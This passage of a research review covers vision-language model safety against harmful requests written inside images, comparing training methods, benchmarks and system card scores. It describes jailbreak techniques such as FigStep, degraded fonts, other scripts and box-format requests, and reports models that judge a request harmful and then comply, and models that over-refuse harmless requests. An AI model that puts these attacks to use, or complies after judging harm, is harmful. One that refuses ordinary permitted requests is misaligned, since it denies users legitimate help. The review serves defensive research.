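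Large models picked out harmful elements from older safety datasets and wrote questions that each involved two objects. They then replaced the objects' names with phrases such as "the object in the first image" and softened the wording. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, drew the objects. Human reviewers and GPT-4o filtered the results and sorted them by wording. The roughly 4,000 examples whose instructions still sounded dangerous became the training set, and the neutrally worded ones became the test set. The training data have the leakage problem described earlier because the typed words reveal some of the harm.

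Ding and colleagues generated the target replies by prompting InternVL2.5-78B to identify what was in both pictures, reason about the risk they posed given the instruction, and then give a safe response. They added 500 ordinary questions and fine-tuned the smaller InternVL2.5-8B on the mixture. They call this method MIRage.

These pictures show objects and scenes, so the replies train a model to describe images rather than transcribe them. FigStep tests whether this training carries over to requests written inside images. Ding and colleagues also rewrote VLGuard's refusals to include reasoning, which allows a comparison of two kinds of reply on the same images. The table gives percentages for InternVL2.5-8B. The middle columns show how often the model responded appropriately on MSSBench, which pairs harmless-sounding questions with pictures of safe or dangerous situations. The last column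 is average accuracy on five general benchmarks.

| Training | FigStep success | Safe situations | Dangerous situations | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 99.7 | 3.0 | 60.5 |
| VLGuard, plain refusals | 0.0 | 63.3 | 60.3 | – |
| VLGuard, reasoned replies | 0.6 | 88.3 | 35.4 | 58.5 |
| MIS, reasoned replies | 0.6 | 87.7 | 40.0 | 61.3 |
| MIS, replies starting with "I'm sorry" | – | 43.7 | 72.7 | 59.9 |

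Training on plain refusals worked as well on FigStep as training on reasoned replies, but reasoned replies did less damage elsewhere. MIS training more than tripled the refusal rate on MOSSBench's harmless requests, from 5.7% to 20.3%, while VLGuard training raised it to 87.3%.

It is less clear whether the reasoning improved the model's judgement. A rough measure of judgement on MSSBench is the gap between the share of dangerous situations that a model handled properly and the share of safe ones that it mishandled. For VLGuard, this gap was about 24 points with either kind of reply, so the reasoned replies made InternVL less cautious but no better at telling the situations apart. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the gap fell from 26 points with plain refusals to 14 with reasoned replies. MIS gives better evidence for reasoning, with a gap of 28 points for reasoned replies and 16 for replies that open with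 an apology. MSSBench may also undervalue reasoned replies, because it marks a helpful answer to a safe question as wrong if the answer adds a warning.

General ability rose by an average of 0.83 percentage points after MIS training. Two thirds of that came from a 2.8-point rise on MuirBench, a test with several images per question. Practice with pairs of pictures may explain much of the MuirBench gain. Without the 500 ordinary questions, the average gain was 0.06 points, so the safest reading is that this training does not harm general ability.

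Evidence from another task suggests that including reasoning in the training replies can improve a model's judgement about when to decline. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a model that learns to decline image edits that can't be done. When trained on replies with reasoning, it declined 93.0% of impossible edits and completed 74.3% of possible ones, compared with 80.1% and 66.3% when generic refusals replaced those replies. The difference was largest for mazes, where the model has to work out whether a solution exists. The comparison rests on a single training run and covers impossible edits rather than harmful requests.

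### A text-only teacher

For *Think in Safety* (2025), Lou, Li and colleagues had one model write detailed captions for pictures from VLGuard and SPA-VL. They gave the captions to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that processes only text, and had it write the safety reasoning under explicit guidelines. Another model and human annotators then removed flawed examples, including ones that mentioned a caption. *MSR-Align* (2025) uses a similar method, with GPT-4o reasoning from written safety policies.

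Lou and colleagues fine-tuned two reasoning models on their dataset, TiS. The table shows FigStep's success rate in per cent, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Training data | R1-Onevision | LLaVA-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 84.8 |
| VLGuard | 36.6 | 62.6 |
| SPA-VL | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| MIS | 68.0 | 59.6 |
| TiS, answers only | 20.8 | 28.6 |
| TiS, reasoning and answers | 15.8 | 12.2 |

Most of the improvement appeared without the reasoning, and adding it helped both models further. On MM-SafetyBench, however, the answer-only versions were slightly safer, because longer reasoning sometimes led a model to treat a harmful request as neutral.

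MIS did far worse here than in Ding and colleagues' tests. The two models tested here were different from theirs and already produced long reasoning, which MIS's replies don't imitate. The choice of judge also matters. On the untrained InternVL2.5-8B, Lou and colleagues measured a FigStep success rate of 71.4%, while Ding and colleagues, using Llama Guard, measured 38.8%. With a stricter judge, the rate after MIS training might therefore have been higher than 0.6%.

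### Rewarding the right verdict

Reinforcement learning can weight the safety verdict more heavily than supervised training does. *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has a model caption the image first. The model then labels the image, the typed text and their combination as safe or unsafe, and finally answers or refuses. For a harmful request written inside the image, the right labels would be unsafe for the image, safe for the typed text and unsafe for the combination.

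A simple program scores each reply. A reply in the wrong format gets nothing. Otherwise the reward is

R = 0.5 × R_tag + 0.5 × R_behaviour

R_tag is zero if the combined label is wrong. If it is right, R_tag is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is right. R_behaviour is 1 if the combined label is right and the model acts on it, by refusing an unsafe request or answering a safe one. A model that labels everything correctly and then complies with a harmful request gets an overall reward of 0.5 instead of 1.

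Training compares eight replies to the same input. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. If six replies judge correctly and refuse while two judge correctly and comply, the average reward is 0.875. The advantages are about +0.58 for refusing and −1.73 for complying, so the update makes the model less likely to comply after judging a request harmful.

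Rong and colleagues trained on about 3,000 examples from VLGuard, SPA-VL and a set of 300 typed items that they rendered as images. The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The FigStep column shows the average safety rating given by GPT-4o-mini, out of 100, so it isn't comparable with a success rate. The other columns are percentages.

| Method | FigStep safety rating | MOSSBench refused | General ability |
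|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 21.0 | 78.0 |
| ECSO | 92.4 | 26.3 | 78.0 |
| VLGuard | 97.3 | 95.0 | 16.9 |
| TiS | 98.3 | 64.0 | 52.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 99.6 | 20.0 | 78.8 |

SafeGRPO had the best FigStep rating without refusing more harmless requests, the strongest combined result among these training methods. VLGuard's general ability scores collapsed partly because the model stopped giving answers in the form that the benchmarks expect. The 300 pictures of text probably helped SafeGRPO on FigStep, but there was no run without them to show how much. The tests also include no harmless requests in FigStep's layout.

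SafeGRPO's reward doesn't depend on whether the caption is accurate, so a model could misread an image and still get full marks by guessing the labels. *SaFeR-VLM* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a separate model that scores the reasoning and the answer from 1 to 10. Invented image content caps both scores at 4, and vague references to the image lose 2 to 4 points. When a draft is unsafe, the model explains what was wrong and tries again, and training uses the corrected version. The paper's six safety benchmarks don't include FigStep.

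The judge in *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety* (2026) receives the question, a list of hazards and the model's answer, but not the image. It rewards an answer that names a hazard and explains the danger. Rendered text allows a stricter check, because the developer knows every word in the image. The reward could include the share of characters transcribed correctly, 1 − E/N, where E is the number of wrong characters and N is the total. This would train the reading step directly, while the other rewards train the verdict and the reply.

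### Reading correctly and still complying

A model that can transcribe a harmful request in an image may still answer it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 transcribed 92% of the characters in Song and colleagues' low-resolution pictures. It answered 42.9% of the role-play requests in these pictures but none of the same requests when they were typed. The transcriptions came from a separate test, so the model hadn't written out the text before answering.

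A model can also reason safely and then give a harmful answer. After TiS training, this happened on 15.6% of FigStep requests with R1-Onevision and 11.8% with LLaVA-CoT. These were nearly all of the attacks that still succeeded, which made up 15.8% and 12.2% of requests. Better reasoning alone could hardly lower these rates, because the answers didn't follow from the reasoning.

R1-Onevision's reasoning was safe in 97.2% of cases, but only 84% of those cases ended in a safe answer. If the imaginary model from the earlier arithmetic also acted on its verdicts only 84% of the time, it would read, judge and refuse 77% of harmful requests (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.84) instead of 92%.

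The mismatch between reasoning and answer can be much larger. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested VisionReasoner, a model that reasons before locating things in a picture. On one set of requests involving social bias, its reasoning supported refusal 64.5% to 68.1% of the time, depending on the system prompt, but fewer than 1% of its answers were refusals. SafeGRPO's behaviour reward targets this kind of failure, whereas supervised training only shows the model examples in which the reasoning and answer agree.

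Reasoning can even make compliance more likely. Lou and colleagues found that attack success rates were 11.5 points higher on average for reasoning models than for the models they were built from. LLaVA-CoT had the largest rise on FigStep, from 55.8% to 84.8%. Some models identified the harm in their reasoning but still answered, treating the request as fiction or education. The extra training that produced these models may also have weakened refusal in other ways, so the reasoning may not explain the whole rise. The effect can be small for rendered text in newer models. In Li and colleagues' tests, the thinking variant of Qwen3.5-9B refused about six points less often.

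Prompts that ask for reasoning have the same weakness. When Ding and colleagues told Qwen2-VL-7B to think step by step, the attack success rate on the easier part of the MIS test rose from 90.0% to 95.9%. A prompt that asked it to assess safety first lowered the rate only to 70.6%, while MIS training lowered it to 1.7%. Song and colleagues' prompt did much better, probably because their model was far larger and because a transcription of a written request contains all of the harmful content, whereas a model that has described two objects still has to work out the danger.

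### Longer replies

Transcribing the text takes time. Song and colleagues' prompt increased the average reply length by 102%. The delay grows with the amount of text in the image, since a full page can take hundreds of tokens to copy before the answer begins.

Training a model to give a short description adds less delay. After MIS training, InternVL2.5-8B took 4.2 seconds instead of 3.6 on MSSBench's safe questions. On the harder MIS requests, its time fell from 6.2 seconds to 4.2, presumably because a warning is shorter than a set of instructions. The added delay therefore mainly affects people asking ordinary questions. A developer could limit it by having the model transcribe only when the user asks it to act on text in an image, but the model would then have to recognise those cases before writing anything.

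## Whether the training carries over to new fonts, layouts and scripts

Most tests so far have used neat black type on a white background. People also send photographs of handwritten notes, coloured posters and text in other alphabets, and a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in one style may still answer them in another. No published study seems to have trained a model to refuse requests in some renderings and then tested it on the same requests in others. The closest evidence comes from models without such training, from comparisons between languages and from training with noisy images. A 2026 study also measured the effect of changing the form of the answer instead of the form of the request.

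### What a held-out test needs

A held-out rendering is a font, layout or script that appears in the test but not in the training data. To test one properly, a researcher would take harmful requests that the model hasn't trained on and draw each in both a familiar style and a held-out one. If the two styles contained different requests, a difference in refusals might come from the requests. The training data should also exclude a whole kind of rendering, such as all handwriting, since a slightly larger size of a familiar font differs little from what the model has seen. Harmless requests in the same styles would show whether the model refuses all handwriting.

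The test also has to measure reading. If a model can give a harmful answer only to a request that it has read, then

attack success rate = r × a

where r is the share of requests the model reads correctly and a is the share of those that it answers. Suppose a model reads 98% of requests in a familiar font and answers 5% of them, for an attack success rate of 4.9%. It reads only 50% of the same requests in handwriting and answers 9% of those, for a rate of 4.5%. The attack success rate has gone down, although the model is now nearly twice as likely to answer a request that it can read. Dividing each rate by the reading accuracy recovers the 5% and the 9%.

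The refusal rate can also understate how well the training carries over. If this model refuses every other request that it reads and none that it misreads, its refusal rate drops from 93.1% to 45.5%, mostly because it misreads requests.

Asking a model to transcribe the harmful images doesn't always work as a way to measure r. In *Seeing the Threat* (2025), Llama 3.2 Vision consistently refused to say what was written in images like FigStep's, and LLaVA tried but couldn't transcribe the words accurately. When the researchers converted LLaVA's image vectors into the nearest words, fragments such as "illegal" still appeared, so a model may pick up the topic of a text that it can't transcribe.

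Researchers can keep refusals from distorting a measure of reading by testing models on harmless text in the same style. *Text2VLM* (Downer, Craven and colleagues, 2025) included such a check when moving the key words of typed requests into images. Four open models understood nearly all of a set of harmless questions when typed, but clearly fewer when the key words were in an image. The measure is less useful for harmful requests because it counts any refusal as a sign of understanding, so a model that refused every image of text would get a perfect score on them.

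A new style can also change refusals for reasons unrelated to the words, as blank pictures did in tests by Zhang and colleagues. They cite an experiment by Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem on safety in physical settings, in which a red circle drawn on an image led to a refusal rate of 73.1% and a white circle in the same place to 41.8%. A model might therefore refuse a request in red letters more often than one in black because of the colour alone, so the blank control picture should match the picture containing the request in size and colours.

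### FigStep in colour and in handwriting

In 2023, Gong and colleagues tested three versions of FigStep's images on 50 questions. The default version used bold black type on white. The varied version used random colours for the text and background, and one of three styles from a single font family. The third version was handwritten. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Default | Varied | Handwritten |
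|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 72 | 68 | 64 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama-2-Chat) | 72 | 46 | 22 |
| CogVLM | 64 | 40 | 30 |

The default figures match the HarmBench classifier's low counts, so the true rates were probably higher throughout.

None of these models had safety training on images, and nothing in their training would make them more careful with handwriting than with print. Gong and colleagues attribute the differences to how well each model recognises images, which is very likely right, although they didn't separately measure how well the models read the text. LLaVA's drop of eight points amounts to four questions and could easily be chance, but MiniGPT-4's drop of 50 points is far too large to be chance.

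If a developer had given MiniGPT-4 some safety training and then tested it only on handwriting, an attack success rate of 22% would have looked like a good result, even though the model already had that rate without the safety training.

Newer models seem less sensitive to lettering. In tests by Li and colleagues, refusal rates stayed within about four points when handwriting or poster lettering replaced plain type, but the harmful request also appeared in the text prompt, not only in the image.

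### Small print, blur and rotation

The most detailed study of legibility is *Reading Between the Pixels*, by researchers at Cisco. They gave four models 1,000 harmful requests, most of them already worded to get around refusals, both as typed text and as images in twelve font sizes. They also rotated, blurred or recoloured the images at one of the middle sizes. For the three commercial models, they turned off the hosting service's safety filters. GPT-4o graded the replies, counting an attack as successful if the reply contained anything useful to someone with harmful intent. The table shows some of the success rates in per cent.

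| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |
| Image, 6 pixels | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| Image, 8 pixels | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| Image, 10 pixels | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| Image, 20 pixels | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| 20 pixels, repeated | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| 20 pixels, colours inverted | 5.4 | 17.4 | 74.0 | 43.5 |
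| 20 pixels, turned 30 degrees | 6.1 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| 20 pixels, heavy blur | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |

Success rises steeply up to about 10 pixels and then levels off. Inverting the colours made no real difference. The repeated run at 20 pixels differs from the original by up to five points, so smaller differences in the table mean little. Rotation roughly halved the success rate on every model except GPT-4o. (The paper's text describes Claude as less affected, but its rate fell from 18.0% to 8.3%.)

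GPT-4o and Claude answered far fewer of these requests when they were shown as images than when they were typed, the reverse of FigStep's result in 2023. Part of the difference comes from 229 requests that include machine-generated strings of characters. GPT-4o answered 76.4% of these when typed and 4.9% when shown as images, probably because such strings depend on exact tokens. Claude's rate also fell, from 42.8% to 21.0%, on 582 requests that used ordinary written disguises instead.

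To see whether a simple measurement could predict these success rates, the researchers used two embedding models and computed

d = ‖ v_image / ‖v_image‖ − v_text / ‖v_text‖ ‖

where v_image is the vector for the picture and v_text is the vector for the same words as text. A smaller d means that the embedding model represents the picture more like its text. Across the twelve font sizes, the success rate rose as d fell, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 depending on the models.

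Much of this correlation comes from the two smallest sizes. From 10 pixels up, the distance in one of the embedding models keeps shrinking, from 1.192 to 1.090, while the success rates barely change. For Claude, the correlation with that distance is −0.73 over all twelve sizes but about +0.8 over the ten larger ones, calculated from the published averages. The distance seems to indicate whether a model can read the text at all, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether the model will refuse a request it can read.

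*One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026), a follow-up paper, also distinguishes whether the model can read the text from whether it refuses to comply. According to a Cisco blog post about the work, the researchers selected 50 requests that had worked on both GPT-4o and Claude as typed text but failed on both as degraded images, then sorted the failures by cause. With 6-pixel print, GPT-4o failed to read 35 of the 50 requests and refused only 10, but with text turned on its side, it refused 28 and failed to read 12. With heavy blur, Claude returned nothing for 39 of the 50.

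GPT-4o's attack success rate of 0.3% at 6 pixels is therefore poor evidence of safety. If these 50 requests are typical, a model that could read text this small would lose most of that near-perfect score unless it also refused the requests.

### Other languages and scripts

Tests across languages can also confuse a model's ability to read a request with its tendency to refuse it, and the confusion matters more here because people actually write in these languages. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, translated a standard set of harmful requests into 12 languages. They gave models the translations as typed text with a plain black image, and the harmful phrases as images in each language's own script with a harmless typed prompt.

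Two of the models Malik and colleagues studied, PALO and PARROT, learned to handle images in several languages mainly from translated examples added late in training. When the writing in the image was English, up to 35% of PALO's replies and 39% of PARROT's were unsafe. With Bengali, Hindi or Urdu writing, PALO's rate was between 0% and 4%, but it almost never refused these images. It described scenes that weren't there or wrote incoherent text because it hadn't understood the script. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure".

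Qwen3-VL, whose developers used several languages throughout training, gave unsafe replies to 5% to 16% of the images, depending on the languages of the prompt and of the writing in the image, with no collapse for non-English scripts. On typed requests, it did best in English (3% unsafe) and worst in Bengali (16%). PALO showed the opposite pattern, with low unsafe rates in Bengali and Urdu and some of its highest in English. A model that understands Bengali can also follow harmful requests written in Bengali, and Qwen3-VL's refusals seem weaker in that language than in English.

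The figures only partly support Malik and colleagues' view that Qwen3-VL's results on images are a sign of genuine safety across languages. The model refused between 4% and 21% of the images and gave unsafe replies to at most 16%, so at least 63% of its replies were neither refusals nor unsafe. Some of these may have been sensible answers, and others may have come from misreading.

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers ten languages. The team redrew the writing in each image with suitable fonts, and people checked that it was legible. The benchmark separates requests whose harm is mainly in the image from those whose harm is mainly in the typed text. For three generations of Qwen models, the table compares attack success rates (in per cent) in English and Chinese with those in the other eight languages.

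| Models | Image harm, English and Chinese | Image harm, others | Typed harm, English and Chinese | Typed harm, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 43.6 | 35.9 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 37.8 | 37.4 | 49.7 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 26.4 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 35.7 |

The success rate of harmful images was almost eight points lower in languages other than English and Chinese with Qwen2-VL, but more than three points higher with Qwen3-VL. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower rates in the other languages mostly to failures to read or interpret the image, and predict that better models will expose risks that poor reading now hides. The Qwen results fit that prediction. But the success rate also fell faster in English and Chinese, which suggests that the newer models' safety training helped most in those two languages.

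These figures are an imperfect test of rendered text. A third of the images contained no writing, and the typed question changed language along with the image. The "other" languages also include French, German, Spanish and Japanese, so the comparison provides little evidence about rare ones.

To identify why a model fails to refuse, a test needs three measurements in each language: how often the model refuses typed harmful requests, how often it refuses the same requests as images, and how accurately it transcribes harmless images of text. If the model answers harmful Bengali requests both typed and as images, it hasn't learned to refuse in Bengali. If it refuses them when typed but answers them as images, refusal hasn't carried over to Bengali images. If it can't transcribe ordinary Bengali text, its refusal rate on Bengali images doesn't show whether refusal carried over.

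Script can matter even when the language stays the same. In *Not Truly Multilingual*, Singh, Pawar and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about images in Punjabi's three scripts, Gurmukhi, Shahmukhi and Roman. Across ten models, accuracy on the same tasks differed by as much as 16% between scripts. The study didn't measure refusals, but its design would work well for testing them because only the script changes between versions.

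### Training with other styles or with noise

A few training experiments come close to a held-out test of rendering style. In one, supervised training on FigStep's images barely reduced the success of Jailbreak in Pieces, and in another, Balaji and colleagues tested on more varied pictures of text. But in both, the requests or the attack changed along with the style, so neither result isolates the effect of the rendering.

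Even less research has tested text spread over several images. Gong and colleagues found that attacks splitting the text this way succeeded more often than single-image attacks on GPT-4V and GPT-4o. They attribute this to a separate text detector that missed words when they were split up, so the result may reflect that detector more than what the models had learned.

Robust-VLGuard is the clearest attempt to train on varied images, but its variation is random noise (small random changes to the pixels). Wang and colleagues added noise to each training image with a probability of 70%, at a strength (standard deviation) between 0.01 and 0.15. They tested the models on 1,200 typed prompts that tend to produce toxic text, paired with clean or noisy images. The table shows the percentage of replies that an automatic classifier rated toxic.

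| Model | Safety data | Clean image | Noisy image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | none | 50.5 | 57.2 |
| | VLGuard | 27.7 | 39.9 |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 29.9 | 34.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 57.7 | 60.1 |
| | VLGuard | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 43.6 | 42.3 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | none | 34.8 | 44.1 |
| | VLGuard | 41.3 | 43.7 |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 16.0 | 16.5 |

When InternVL2 had been trained on VLGuard, adding noise to the images raised its rate of toxic replies by 12 points, undoing a good part of the training's benefit. The increase was less than 5 points after training on Robust-VLGuard. That training also preserved more of the model's general ability. InternVL2 scored 56.2 on MM-Vet with clean images, compared with 42.9 after VLGuard and 59.9 before any safety training. These gains can't all be credited to the noise used in training, because the two training sets also contain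 different examples.

The test used noise of strength 0.1, well inside the training range, so even this isn't a held-out test. Noise is also a poor substitute for a new font. When Gong and colleagues added visible noise to FigStep's images, the attack success rate stayed at 92% on LLaVA and fell only from 90% to 86% on MiniGPT-4. Large letters are still easy to read through noise, whereas MiniGPT-4 had failed to read handwriting most of the time.

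Training images in many fonts and layouts would be quick to generate. Gong and colleagues' script drew 50 images in 1.2 seconds, and a developer could randomise the font, size, colour and arrangement of each image. The harmless examples would need the same variety, or the model might learn to refuse any request in unusual lettering.

### A change in the form of the answer

The best evidence on how far refusals carry over comes from changing the form of the answer instead of the request. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) compared how five models responded to the same harmful questions about the same images when they replied in words and when they had to mark something in the image with a point or a box, a skill developers call grounding. A program that controls a computer can click on such a point, and a robot can move towards it, so a harmful answer could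 lead directly to a harmful action.

The study used 15,401 matched pairs, nearly 95% of them about social stereotypes and the rest about direct harm or physical danger. Models that refused to answer in words often drew a box when asked for one. When models were asked for a point or box instead of words, average refusal fell from 62.9% to 19.4% for direct harm, from 75.9% to 16.7% for stereotypes and from 43.8% to 12.7% for physical danger. Refusal fell for every model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused most often overall.

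Poor visual perception can't explain the gap, since the image and the question are identical in both versions. The scoring may even understate the gap, because the judge counted an empty answer or a box around something clearly irrelevant as a refusal, and some of these may have been failures to find the target.

Safety instructions in the system prompt didn't close the gap. One version let the models refuse by returning harmless placeholder coordinates. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal of direct-harm boxes from 9.7% to 39.5%, but it also raised the model's refusal of harmless questions in the matching control set from 0% to 43.7% when it answered in words.

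Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained the language model on harmful requests paired with refusals, ordinary box-drawing tasks, and harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. For the harmless requests, the training answers were the model's own correct replies. They then removed parts of the data to see what each part contributed. The table shows refusal rates in per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B. The training data included no examples from the physical-danger set. MOSSBench contains harmless requests.

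| Safety examples | Direct harm, boxes | Physical danger, boxes | Direct harm, words | Physical danger, words | MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 4.9 | 78.0 | 45.7 | 15.3 |
| Both forms | 96.5 | 68.9 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 24.7 |
| Words only | 1.8 | 3.0 | 86.5 | 63.4 | 27.3 |
| Boxes only | 94.2 | 71.3 | 95.6 | 84.8 | 55.0 |

Refusals taught in words didn't carry over to boxes. The model became more likely to refuse in words but even less likely to refuse when asked for a box. It had only 20 refusals to learn from in that run, compared with 100 in the boxes-only run, but those 20 were enough to change its answers in words. It probably kept drawing boxes because all its remaining box-drawing examples ended with one. The text-only safety training by Zong and colleagues may have failed on images for a similar reason.

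Refusals taught with boxes carried over to words. Training also improved refusals on the physical-danger set, though unevenly. After training on both forms, the model refused 97.2% of box requests that would harm a person, but only 59.0% of those that would damage the robot and 64.0% of those that would damage property.

These results show that a model can treat a harmful request differently when its format changes but its meaning doesn't. They don't show how refusals would carry over between fonts, because the requests were typed and the images were scenes. If lettering has a similar effect, a developer would need training examples of both refusals and ordinary answers in each broad style, since a style that appeared only with ordinary answers could teach the model to comply.

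The effect of the harmless training examples was just as limited to requests of the same form. When the training data had no harmless requests answered in words, the model refused 55.0% of the requests in MOSSBench. When it had no harmless look-alike requests, the model refused at least 99.8% of the harmful box requests and every harmless request in the stereotype control set.

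## How deployed assistants have answered rendered-text requests since 2023

Most of these experiments tested open models without other safeguards. An assistant such as ChatGPT can also have filters that read the text in an uploaded image, along with other protections, and people outside the company see only the combined result. OpenAI has published figures on harmful images since September 2023, and outside researchers have tested both its models and Anthropic's Claude. Harmful requests shown as plain text in an image seem to succeed less often than they did in 2023, but it is much harder to tell how much of that change comes from training.

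### FigStep on GPT-4V and GPT-4o

Gong and colleagues tried 50 FigStep questions, five from each of the ten topics, on two OpenAI models. GPT-4V, the 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images, answered 18% of the questions when they were typed and 34% when they were pictures. GPT-4o, released in 2024, answered 28% when they were typed and 48% when they were pictures. Variants of the attack succeeded between 52% and 70% of the time across the two models.

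The GPT-4V result is hard to interpret because the pictures and the typed questions may not have had the same number of tries. The researchers sent each picture to GPT-4V ten times, but it is unclear how many times they sent each typed question, or how many times they sent either kind to GPT-4o. Their usual number was five. If all 50 questions were equally likely to work on each try, a 34% success rate after ten tries would mean only about 19% after five. If the same 17 questions worked nearly every time, the rate after five tries would also be 34%. So if the typed questions had five tries each, the true difference for GPT-4V is between 1 and 16 points.

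Fifteen of the 50 questions are requests for legal, financial or health advice, which adds more doubt. GPT-4V answered nine of the typed questions and GPT-4o answered 14, and all of those could have been advice questions. When the questions were shown as pictures, GPT-4V answered 17 and GPT-4o answered 24, so at least two of GPT-4V's answers and nine of GPT-4o's were on the more dangerous topics. GPT-4o's result is therefore better evidence that a commercial assistant would act on a plainly harmful request in a picture.

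Both models still did much better than the open models of 2023, which answered 82.5% of FigStep's pictures on average. Gong and colleagues credit a filter that OpenAI had put in front of GPT-4V to read text in images. Their own experiments suggest that such a filter would miss many harmful requests. A free text-recognition program could read the text in 89% of FigStep's pictures, but OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 30% of the extracted requests as harmful, and Llama-2-Chat, used as a classifier, flagged 40%. A filter that blocked 30% would have let about 35 of the 50 requests through to GPT-4V, but only 17 succeeded. Unless OpenAI's own filter was much stricter than its public tool, GPT-4V itself must have declined or mishandled many of the other requests that reached it.

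### Training and filters behind GPT-4V

OpenAI knew about the problem before FigStep. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, OpenAI's description of the model's safety tests and safeguards, is dated 25 September 2023. It gives a picture of a written request for bomb-making help as an example of how a user might get around safeguards for typed text. The company ran uploaded images through text-recognition software and calculated moderation scores for any text it found.

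OpenAI also trained the model on harmful requests that combined text and pictures. GPT-4 picked the two most harmful short phrases in each typed request, and OpenAI replaced each phrase with a picture from the web, such as a knife in place of a word for killing. People removed the poor substitutions. After this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice, and the share of its refusals that OpenAI considered suitably brief rose from 44.4% to 72.2%.

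These examples are closer to pictures of scenes than to rendered text, because the images show objects and the rest of the sentence stays typed. The 97.2% is therefore little evidence about a full request written inside an image. OpenAI tested that case separately by turning typed requests that the model should refuse into screenshots. GPT-4V and its "refusal system" together refused 100% of them, the company's internal target.

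Ten weeks later, Gong and colleagues were getting harmful answers out of GPT-4V. Both results can be right, because FigStep asks the model to complete a text instead of answering a question, includes requests for advice that OpenAI may not have put in its refusal set, and had ten attempts per picture. OpenAI had also turned typed jailbreaks into screenshots, but only ones it already knew about. A perfect score on familiar requests in screenshots didn't guarantee refusal when the framing changed. Similarly, rewording the typed prompt restored some of FigStep's successes on LLaVA models trained with VLGuard.

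### Image scores from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

By 2025 OpenAI had switched its image tests from measuring refusals to measuring the share of replies that don't break its content policy, which it calls "not_unsafe". A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details can pass, and so can a reply that misreads the picture. The tests use six categories of disallowed requests that combine text and an image.

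OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) gives scores for two versions of GPT-5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published 16 days later, repeats the test on both versions and adds newer models. The table shows the percentage of replies that passed. Its first two columns both cover the version of GPT-5 Instant that OpenAI launched on 3 October.

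| Category | GPT-5 Instant, October addendum | GPT-5 Instant, November addendum | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |
| Extremism | 98.6 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| Illicit activity | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Attack planning | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Self-harm | 99.4 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.6 | 93.6 |
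| Erotic content | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Nearly every score is close to the maximum, so the test can still show a decline but hardly any further improvement. GPT-5.1 Thinking's unsafe replies about self-harm rose from 2.4% to 6.4%, which OpenAI acknowledged as a regression. That four-point change is about twice the difference between the two self-harm scores for the same version of GPT-5 Instant. GPT-5.1 Instant's smaller decline in score, from 97.5% to 96.0%, could easily be noise.

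Neither addendum gives the number of images or the number that contain a written request. If most of the images show scenes or objects, a model could fail on every rendered request and still score well. The typed text accompanying the images may also reveal the harm, as it does in many academic tests.

GPT-5.1 Thinking passed 86.0% of the time on typed requests for help with non-violent crime and 98.0% of the time on illicit requests with images. OpenAI built the typed benchmark from cases its earlier models had handled badly, so comparing the scores doesn't show that the model is safer with images or measure the gap in refusals between typed and image requests.

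Comparing scores between documents can be even more misleading. Both addenda include a typed jailbreak test based on StrongReject, an academic benchmark. The August version of GPT-5 Instant passed between 92.6% and 96.7% of the time in the October addendum, depending on the type of harm, but 68.3% of the time in the November one. Both addenda tested the same version, so the test, the grading or the mix of requests must have changed.

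OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with the same family of image tests and called the measure "safe completion". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model generally improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a decline on hateful content that wasn't statistically significant. The card also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because OpenAI's policies, graders and data change.

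The more important change may be in how OpenAI trains and tests for jailbreaks. It used new "robustness safety training" for Astra and tested the model with prompts from automated attackers. Half of the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. A second test lets the attacker adjust to the model's replies, and Astra passes only if it resists all n attempts, which is much harder than passing on a single reply.

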